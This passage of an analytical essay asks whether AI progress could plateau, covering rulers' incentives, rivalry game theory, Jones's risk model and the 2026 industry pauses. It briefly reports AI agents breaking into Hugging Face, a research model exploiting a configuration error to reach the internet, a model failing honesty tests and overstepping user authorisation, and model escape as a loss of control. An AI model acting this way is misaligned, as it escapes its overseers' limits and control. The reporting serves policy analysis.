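The historical evidence for the theory is also less precise than its mathematics. Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical interpretations "necessarily speculative" and have no direct measure of how entrenched each ruler was. The tsar personally appointed every minister and had to agree to every policy, so he looks very entrenched, yet they class him among the rulers who feared replacement. They class Britain's aristocrats as secure, although they gradually gave up power through reforms. Without an independent measure of entrenchment, it is easy to classify a ruler to fit the theory after seeing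 what he did.

### What a secure group might still want

Even people with unlimited food, housing and servants might want to live longer. A 70-year-old ruler can't wait a century for a cure for ageing, so he has a strong reason to fund faster medical research. He may not need better AI for this, since large numbers of human-level systems could do a lot of biology research. But if they made slow progress, he would be tempted to build more capable AI, with little to lose because he would soon die anyway.

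A cure for ageing would change a ruler's incentives. Suppose he faces a 1 per cent chance of overthrow each year. If he has 15 years to live, he has about an 86 per cent chance of dying in office. If he doesn't age, he has an even chance of losing power within 69 years and will almost certainly lose it eventually. He would therefore have much more reason to eliminate small risks, including those from dangerous research. A ruler who wants to live longer could drive AI progress until it produces a cure, and then help to stop it.

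Security concerns could also either stop progress or sustain it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI guard may fail to understand what a more capable AI system is doing, so a dominant institution might need to keep its own AI the most capable. It could do this by improving that AI or by banning anything better. A ban requires no new research, but it has to hold every year, wherever people have enough chips. If one hidden project succeeds, the regime discovers too late that it is behind. A cautious ruler might prefer to publicly ban AI research but keep his own laboratory as insurance, which would allow capability to keep growing.

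Finnveden and colleagues are least certain about cyberattacks, which could do more damage in a world that a single body controls than in one with many independent systems. Better defences might require more capable AI. Building it would be hard to reconcile with a policy of never building anything that the regime's present systems can't fully check.

An ambitious ruler's desire to settle space is harder to satisfy than his personal needs. A person can eat only so much, but someone who wants as many people as possible to live happily, or to follow his religion, would always benefit from another planet. A regime with more modest aims would still have to worry about emigrants, because a colony beyond its reach could grow into a rival. It could forbid departures or settle the available planets first. Settling them would require much better spacecraft, but not necessarily more capable AI.

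One willing and able member is enough to keep progress going, so none of these wants has to be common among the rulers. If each of 100 members independently has a 1 per cent chance of wanting more capable AI badly enough to build it, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. With 2,000 members, as in Harkaway's novel, it is practically certain. Members may also want better AI because they distrust one another. Carvalho's palace households would have separate owners and machines, and each household would have reason to worry about what the others were building.

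The group could agree to ban further AI progress and enforce the ban. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to uphold it. This would prevent the parties from breaking the agreement later, as they can with ordinary treaties. A limit on AI capability might suit members who were roughly equal and afraid of falling behind. A member who was already behind would have less reason to sign, since the limit would make their weaker position permanent. A member who was dying, or who wanted to settle other star systems, would also have less reason to sign. The rest would have to persuade or overpower these members before the ban could take effect, and until then each faction would have a reason to want the best AI it could get.

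## How rivalry between firms and states keeps progress going

Factions that distrust one another can want better AI just to avoid falling behind, even if they have no other need for it. Firms and states are already in this position. A developer whose customers are happy with its model can still lose them to a competitor with a better one, and an army that is strong enough today may not be once its neighbour's weapons improve. This is a problem for any plateau that depends on people being satisfied, because rivals can't all be ahead, however rich they become.

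### Why satisfied rivals might keep going

Two states, A and B, each decide whether to stop or continue AI research without knowing what the other will do. Suppose a state gets 10 from being level with its rival, 19 from being ahead and 0 from being behind. Continuing research subtracts 4 from its payoff, and more capable AI has no value except for getting ahead or keeping up. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

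| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| A continues | 15, 0 | 6, 6 |

If B stops, A gets 15 by continuing and 10 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 6 by continuing and 0 by stopping. Each therefore continues, whatever it expects the other to do. They stay level, but each has spent 4 on research. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The plateau hypothesis is about rulers who already have what they want, so suppose that neither state cares about being ahead. A lead is then worth 10, the same as being level. Continuing gives A 6 for certain, while stopping gives it 10 if B also stops and 0 if B doesn't. A stops only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that B will. Both states would prefer a halt, but each could keep going for fear that the other will.

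Rivals are less likely to halt research when it is cheap. If research cost 1 instead of 4, A would stop only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that B would too. These numbers are invented, but real AI research is also cheap relative to the stakes. The four largest investors in data centres spend about 0.6 per cent of world output, which a government might consider a small price for keeping up with a hostile power.

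### What would let both sides stop

An agreement to stop holds if each state expects to lose by breaking it. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating undetected, *L* what it loses if the other side catches it, and *p* the chance of being caught. A state expects to lose by cheating if *p* · *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *G*.

In the original game, a state that cheats undetected gets 15 instead of 10, so *G* is 5. A state caught cheating gets 6 instead of 10 if the other state responds only by restarting its own research, so *L* is 4. Suppose the other state also threatens sanctions that would reduce the cheat's payoff by a further 16.

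| Response to cheating | Gain if undetected | Expected loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The race resumes | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| The race resumes, with certain sanctions | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| The race resumes, with a one in four chance of sanctions | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| The race resumes, but a secret lead is worth far more | 100 | 4 | 96% |
| The same, with certain sanctions | 100 | 20 | 83% |

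An agreement therefore needs reliable inspection, a credible penalty for cheating, and a limit on how much a cheat can gain. It also helps that states deal with each other for many years, since a state that cheats gains once and may then lose every year afterwards. But this deters cheating only if the victim can still retaliate, which it couldn't do if the other side gained a lead large enough to disarm it.

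Inspection would also get harder with time. Large data centres are easy to find, but more efficient algorithms would make it possible to train the same model in a smaller one. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a forbidden training run that needs 1,000 megawatts today would need about 330 next year and about 4 in five years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power, or the agreement would have to cover research on algorithms, which people can do in an ordinary office.

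### What a monopolist gains from a better model

Competing firms have an incentive to keep up with their rivals, but a secure monopolist has less to gain from improving, as Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962. If a monopolist earns 100 a year from its AI model and would earn 130 from a better one, it gains only 30 by improving, whereas a newcomer that took over the whole market with the better model would gain 130. If that model costs 60 a year to build and run, only the newcomer would build it.

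The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist has more at stake when a newcomer threatens it. It earns 130 if it builds the better model, but may earn nothing if the newcomer builds it first. The monopolist can even have more at stake than the newcomer. Suppose that if the newcomer entered, the two would share the market, and competition would lower prices until the newcomer earned 70 and the monopolist 40. The monopolist would then gain 90 by keeping the newcomer out, which is more than the 70 the newcomer would gain by entering.

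Arrow and his critics describe monopolists in different situations. If a newcomer has a 10 per cent chance of taking the whole market, a monopolist without the better model can expect 90, so the model is worth an extra 40 to it. In this example, it would pay the 60 once it thought the chance of losing the market was above 30 per cent. Gilbert and Newbery's argument is also about patents, which let a monopolist own an invention and never use it. A patent on one method would protect an AI developer less if its rivals could reach the same capability another way.

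Rivalry between firms drives progress only if customers care which model is better. If they didn't, a newcomer couldn't win them over with a more capable model, and firms would compete on price instead. Commercial rivalry therefore strengthens customers' demand for capability but can't replace it. Military rivalry doesn't depend on that demand, because a government that fears an attack will pay for better AI even if no customer wants it.

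### A few developers or one

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, tested how innovation varies with competition. They followed 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in seventeen industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted each firm's patents, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it, and took thinner profit margins as a sign of stronger competition.

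Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition, where margins averaged about 5 per cent after the cost of capital. The study's preferred estimates imply that an industry with a 10 per cent margin would produce about a third fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin over 40 per cent fewer. Because innovation can itself change the level of competition, the study also examined policy changes that governments had made for other reasons, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market. Innovation still peaked at intermediate levels of competition. The same pattern appeared when innovation was measured by research spending instead of patents, but the sample was too small for a statistically significant result.

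They explain the curve with a model of two firms. Suppose a firm with better technology earns 100 and its rival earns nothing, while two firms with equal technology earn 40 each if competition is mild and 10 each if it is fierce.

| Competition | Gain from pulling ahead of an equal | Gain from catching up with a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60 | 40 |
| Fierce | 90 | 10 |

Fierce competition makes evenly matched firms try harder to get ahead of each other, but it discourages a firm that has fallen behind, because catching up would bring it little profit. A bit more competition therefore speeds up innovation where competition is mild, since firms there stay level for long periods. Where competition is already fierce, one firm is usually ahead and the other has largely given up, so more competition slows innovation.

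A handful of AI developers have nearly equal models, which puts them close to the situation in which firms try hardest. Aghion and colleagues also found that industries whose firms were closer in technology innovated more at every level of competition. Price cuts could still give AI developers that have fallen behind less reason to catch up.

The curve suggests that a single developer would still innovate, but less. This evidence is indirect because the curve measures competition by profit margins, which don't show how many firms an industry has. Profit margins are also a poor guide to competition in AI. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue, which would count as more than perfect competition on this measure, but the loss comes largely from heavy investment in growth.

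An older model by the economist Oliver Hart, which Aghion and colleagues describe, fits the plateau hypothesis more closely. Its managers don't value profit for its own sake and mainly want to keep the firm solvent and keep their jobs. More competition still makes these content managers work harder at cutting costs, because the firm might otherwise go bankrupt. A satisfied AI developer with a strong competitor would be under the same pressure.

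### How close the leading developers are

New models have often taken the lead on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4 held it for 352 days from March 2023, more than three times as long as any model since. Epoch AI reports that 17 models led in turn between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. That count includes models that overtook another from the same company. OpenAI's o1 overtook its own o1-mini, for example, so OpenAI held the lead for more than six months in 2024 and 2025. Epoch also counts a change of lead when the new model's score is higher by less than the margin of error.

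In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their scores in a later Epoch AI table are less than 1.5 points apart, which is a sign of close competition.

Open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones. From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed models by 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by four months on average, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The lag is six months if an open model has to outscore the closed one, not just be hard to distinguish from it. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading laboratories don't always release their best models.

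Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis. Every model that led the index in that period was American.

If the leading developer stopped, another American firm could probably overtake it within weeks, and an open or Chinese model within a year. These estimates assume that the followers would keep up their pace without a leader. Some of them train on the leading models' outputs or copy methods that have already worked, so they would have to do more of the research themselves. If all the American developers stopped, China might therefore take longer to pass them than the seven-month gap suggests.

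### How the United States and China describe their contest

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the word AI, while China's State Council calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

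US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China should have no illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release while continuing to compete for supremacy.

Six days later, Washington tightened its controls on AI chips to stop Chinese firms from using them through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump also told Fox News that the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The chips would be just as powerful then, so his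 objection is to China having them while they still confer an advantage.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said AI shouldn't be allowed to act autonomously in "major military actions", and that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control. The disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

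*Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and said it opposed "anything to control or stifle SI". Xi has emphasised cooperation. The same article quotes him telling a conference in Shanghai in July that AI development shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country". He has also offered developing countries open-source systems. Open models suit a country that is behind because they reduce the leader's advantage, so Xi's position needn't mean that he wants slower progress.

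None of these agreements limits how capable AI models can become. The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding, and the military agreement restricts how the two countries use AI, but either country could keep both promises while training ever more capable models. The agreements announced so far also include no inspections and no penalty for breaking them. Any agreement to limit capability would require inspectors to judge what a model can do, and exchanging test methods might eventually help them do that.

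### What could end the rivalry

If one side gained a decisive lead, it might become a dominant institution and lose its competitive reason to keep improving AI. At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, a seven-month lead is about 8 points, and it stays at 8 if both sides improve equally fast. If AI-driven research made the leader ten times faster seven months before its rival sped up too, the leader would gain about 80 points in that time, twice the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI can't yet produce such an acceleration by itself.

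Winning a race can remove the motive to continue, as happened with the race to the Moon. The United States won in 1969, and after 1972 nobody landed there for more than fifty years. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975. Unlike the Moon landings, AI has paying customers, so its progress might depend less on rivalry.

Mergers would reduce the number of rivals that have to stop. Suppose a satisfied developer has five competitors and is 90 per cent sure that each will stop. The chance that all five stop is 59 per cent, just below the 60 per cent it needs in the game. If the five merged into two, the chance would rise to 81 per cent. The rising cost of training could push developers to merge, though competition authorities might object. A government could also combine its country's laboratories into one national project, which would end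 commercial rivalry at home but could intensify rivalry with other countries.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a government couldn't hide such a project and that other states would treat it as a threat. They instead propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first by sabotage or cyberattack and if necessary by missile strike. To limit any conflict, states would put data centres far from cities, agree which projects were acceptable and allow AI-assisted inspections.

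If the threat of attack deterred states from building superintelligence, AI progress could plateau. Each state would improve its AI up to the agreed threshold and then stop because it feared attack rather than because it was content. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi points out that this deterrence depends on every state believing that its rivals take superintelligence seriously, would notice an attempt to build it and would act. He doubts that they would. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and superintelligence is much harder to define than a bomb.

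Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect well-funded sabotage to delay a project by at least a few months. thezvi isn't confident it would do even that, and thinks sabotage will get harder as AI systems take over more of the work and the error checking. A delay of several months is about as long as the gap between American and Chinese models, so repeated sabotage might stop either side from getting far ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed every time to stop progress altogether.

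### Whether competition makes progress inevitable

If rivalry is this hard to end, continued progress may look inevitable. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this argument to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In 1983 Vinge claimed that technology would inevitably transform humanity, but thought it unimportant how. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he named three causes: accelerating technological progress, machines that improve themselves, and people's desire for competitive advantage. He argued that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would do anything to build them first.

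Competition can explain why people keep trying, but it can't guarantee that they succeed. Fisher and Severini describe a possible world in which obstacles multiply faster than the innovations that overcome them, so technology stagnates no matter what people want. They think anyone who calls transformative AI inevitable has to show much more than a motive to build it, including that machines can be intelligent at all and that past trends will continue.

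Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, also argue that believing human-level AI is inevitable helps to make it so, because companies and governments that expect someone to build it hurry to be first. They conclude that if it becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. In their view, more doubt would give governments room to choose. Their evidence comes from the writings of futurists, technologists and sceptics, and they don't measure how much such beliefs affect research spending decisions.

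Whether their criticism applies depends on what the rivals want. A state that values being ahead will continue whether or not it expects its rival to stop, so changing its expectations would achieve little. A satisfied state would stop if it were more than 60 per cent sure that its rival would stop too, but if it believes progress is inevitable, it will expect the rival to continue. Beliefs would therefore matter most among the contented owners whom the plateau hypothesis describes. Doubt that the prize exists could also weaken the race among ambitious states, because it reduces the expected gain from winning and from secretly breaking an agreement to stop.

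## Stopping by choice once people have enough

Even rivals who trusted each other to stop advancing AI would need a reason to stop. Wealth could give them one, as with the ruling family that already had 99 per cent of what it wanted and refused to risk it for the rest. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, but staying alive matters at least as much as before, so they should be less willing to risk their lives for more capable AI.

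### When the risk outweighs the gain

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) turns this reasoning into a rule for when to stop using advanced AI. In his model, each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* and carries a chance *δ* of human extinction. If people choose to stop, their consumption stays permanently at the level it has reached.

To compare the gain with the risk, Jones needs a value for a year of life. Typical American estimates of the value of life are about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

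Suppose another year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent (*g*) and carries a 1 per cent risk of death (*δ*). If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the expected loss is equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption, so people should continue. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. When it is worth ten, the expected loss equals the gain, and they should stop. In general, they should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches *g*/*δ*.

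How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, *γ*. When *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so raising it from six to ten takes a 55-fold increase in consumption (*e*⁴). If consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, this takes 40 years, and humanity has a 67 per cent chance of surviving that long.

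When *γ* is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the one before. The value of a year of life is then 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. This value reaches ten when *c* is 1.57, after about four and a half years.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Years until the stop | Consumption by then | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 67% |
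| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 98% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* falls to five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should stop at once in all three cases. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. No one can use the model to decide when to stop, but it shows how much the best time to stop depends on satiation and on small differences in risk.

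In this model, satiation reduces how much danger people will accept from AI, but it never stops progress by itself. With *γ* at 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that unlimited consumption could provide. But if AI carried no risk, people would still keep advancing it to gain the last seventh, because the model includes no cost of research.

The stop could also be temporary. Jones leaves out safety research, which could reduce the danger and might make it best to pause until AI is safer and then continue. If researchers cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the same formula with *γ* at 2 allows about 27 years of growth before stopping, instead of four and a half. A plateau would therefore last only if nobody could reduce the risk or people stopped trying.

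Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would justify stopping sooner.

### Who would want to stop first

The model has a single planner who decides for everyone, but Jones points out that rich and poor people would disagree. With *γ* at 2 and a 1 per cent risk, the stopping point is consumption of about $63,000 a year. Someone who consumes $20,000 would want about 11 more years of growth to get there, while someone who consumes $80,000 would want to stop immediately.

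A wealthy ruling group would therefore choose to stop AI progress earlier than the population it ruled. Most people consume far less than the average American, so a global vote might favour continuing. But poorer people would have reason to accept the risk of continuing only if they received a share of the gains.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction more than greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when people first adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for different benefits.

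| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk. Halving the death rate justifies a larger one, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra possessions do. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, so the longer life counts as about 67 years and the shorter one as 50. A one-in-four chance of losing the longer life reduces its expected value to about 50 years, so people would accept a risk of about a quarter even if they cared little about getting richer.

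People who have all the goods they want would still have a reason to continue AI research, as an ageing ruler would if he funded it until it produced a cure.

### Whether limited AI could be enough

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks society could get nearly everything it wants from limited AI. In *Engineering the future*, part of *Keep The Future Human*, he proposes banning only systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. He calls the rest "tool" AI. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, would be allowed because it does nothing else. A general assistant at human level could also be allowed if people stayed closely involved in its decisions.

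Aguirre argues that people have barely begun to use existing AI systems, and that physicists and medical researchers would do more with powerful instruments than with machines that replaced them. Under his plan, limits on computing power would keep developers from building superintelligence, and companies would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised. Narrow abilities could keep improving, so only general, autonomous capability would level off.

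He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this a real drawback. He still favors waiting because a catastrophe caused by rushing would be permanent, while waiting keeps the option open. If superintelligence turns out to offer something that tools can't, people can build it once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still benefit.

This reply overlooks the people who would die while humanity waits. About 60 million people die each year, so cures delayed by twenty years would come too late for more than a billion. Jones's results suggest that people would take greater risks for such cures than for other benefits. Aguirre could answer that medical tools might save many of those people anyway, but he doesn't estimate how much more slowly the cures would come.

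His limit would also fall close to the products in strongest demand. The buyers who paid most for frontier models in 2026 mostly used coding agents, which are capable, fairly general and increasingly autonomous, so a limit would take away something they want.

People would disagree about what level of AI is enough. A healthy retiree may be content with today's assistants, while a cancer patient, a general and a mathematician with an unsolved problem may each want more. A majority could vote for a limit, but it would have to enforce the limit on anyone with chips and money who still wanted more.

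### Valuable technologies that people gave up

Societies have sometimes held back from technologies that promised great benefits. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back out of concern about harm to others. AI Impacts has investigated three cases in detail. The table's value estimates come from the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

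| Technology | Value forgone | What held people back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the covid-19 pandemic | Ethics boards had little to gain from approving trials |

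None of these societies had all the cheap energy or medicine it wanted. They gave up the benefits because they feared the dangers or had ethical objections. Having alternatives probably helped, though, because a country that can burn gas or import electricity gives up less by closing its nuclear plants.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines why the restraint lasted. Rules worked best alongside a strong social norm. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have been fined, but it would also have lost its standing with doctors and perhaps gone out of business.

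Regulators also had more reason to block things than to approve them, because the public blames them when something they approved does harm, but rarely when they block something useful. Accidents and abuses then kept people afraid for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of vaccine trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated.

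Restraint also made further restraint more likely. Technologies normally get cheaper as people build more of them, and nuclear plants followed this pattern until about 1970. Regulation and protest then slowed construction, so engineers learned less about building plants cheaply and safely, and the plants stayed expensive. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but nobody can show this without experiments.

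These mechanisms could fail quickly or work only locally. The taboo on geoengineering research weakened after the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had increased more than twentyfold. Italy banned nuclear power while France built many plants.

AI Impacts has doubts about its own cases, mainly because it is unclear who would have gained. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, which power companies can't sell. If no one could have captured most of the value, those who held back gave up less than the total gains. AI companies can charge their customers directly, so they have a stronger reason to continue.

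AI is also further along than geoengineering was when climate scientists discouraged research on it. Thousands of people have built careers on AI, and inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine. A 90 per cent effective ban on nuclear plants prevents most of the harm, but a single system might make a ban on dangerous AI fail entirely.

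### The pauses of 2026

AI companies held back several times in 2026, but none of them did so because it had enough. Early in the year, competition led Anthropic to weaken a safety promise. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that it had dropped the promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

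In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter on "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He added that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

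OpenAI slowed down for more immediate reasons. During a cybersecurity test in July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), cited that attack and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research.

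OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, and by late October they still hadn't verified the company's fixes.

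OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

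Weak demand is a poor explanation for these decisions. OpenAI stopped training in September, the month its sales surged after the launch of GPT-6, and replaced the cancelled model as soon as it had one it considered safe enough.

Anthropic's delay was different because no accident prompted it. In an essay on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives two main reasons for the delay, which were to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

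By early December the delay was still in force. Amodei had said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's account of the delay. Outsiders can't check either the original date or the new one, and Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. In its October share prospectus, the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, well before it presented the delay as safety leadership. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries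 legal risk. If Anthropic's motive was partly good publicity as a newly listed company, that has nothing to do with people having enough either.

A six-week delay is also too short to show up as a plateau. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, roughly half the margin of error for a new model. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research would continue, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

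Lifland quotes Amodei as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Amodei instead wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version. Lifland's model predicts that the longer wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

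Other proposals would slow development more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each company use at most 15 per cent of its computing power for research on new capabilities. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and they want governments to use that time to negotiate something more durable.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on a limit to how well their models predict the next token of a text, and keep to it until they can monitor the models properly. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that he didn't say what the first limit should be and acknowledged that the measure doesn't track the tasks people care about. Reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without improving its score, so capability could keep rising even if every company complied.

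The companies had no binding agreement by early December. Their proposals would let development continue once safety caught up, much as the planner in Jones's model would resume after the risk fell. A company that had all the capability it wanted wouldn't need a waiting period, because it wouldn't be planning another model.

### How long governments could still choose to stop

A society that wants to stop AI progress must also be able to, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose that ability. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. He assumes that governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. He also assumes that rival states would inspect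 one another.

Under this plan, people could keep using existing AI systems that weren't dangerous. That would suit a satisfied public, which would give up future improvements but keep the services it already had.

The plan relies on training being much easier for inspectors to detect than use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips in large data centres, while a cluster of a few chips can run a copy afterwards. Even deleting a dangerous model after training may not help, because the developer can't prove to other states that no copies remain. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

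Barnett sorts the ways of losing control into four groups and judges how reversible each one is. Governments could lose track of the chips through smuggling, stockpiling or sales to many small buyers, and would have difficulty recovering them. Better algorithms, or methods that spread one training run over many small sites, could make the training limit ineffective. Improvements in algorithms are almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget them. A dangerous model could escape or become public, which would also be almost impossible to undo.

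The last category he discusses is politics. As businesses, armies and households come to rely on AI, stopping will look more disruptive. Companies that expect to profit from further progress will lobby against limits, and states may refuse inspections of military sites. He thinks both the lobbying and the refusals can be reversed. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

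Some of these trends could also make people readier to stop. Barnett notes that job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI. He gives no probabilities for the outcomes and says nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Because governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, he recommends that they start early, for example by requiring chips to report their location, encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and keeping chip manufacturing in few places.

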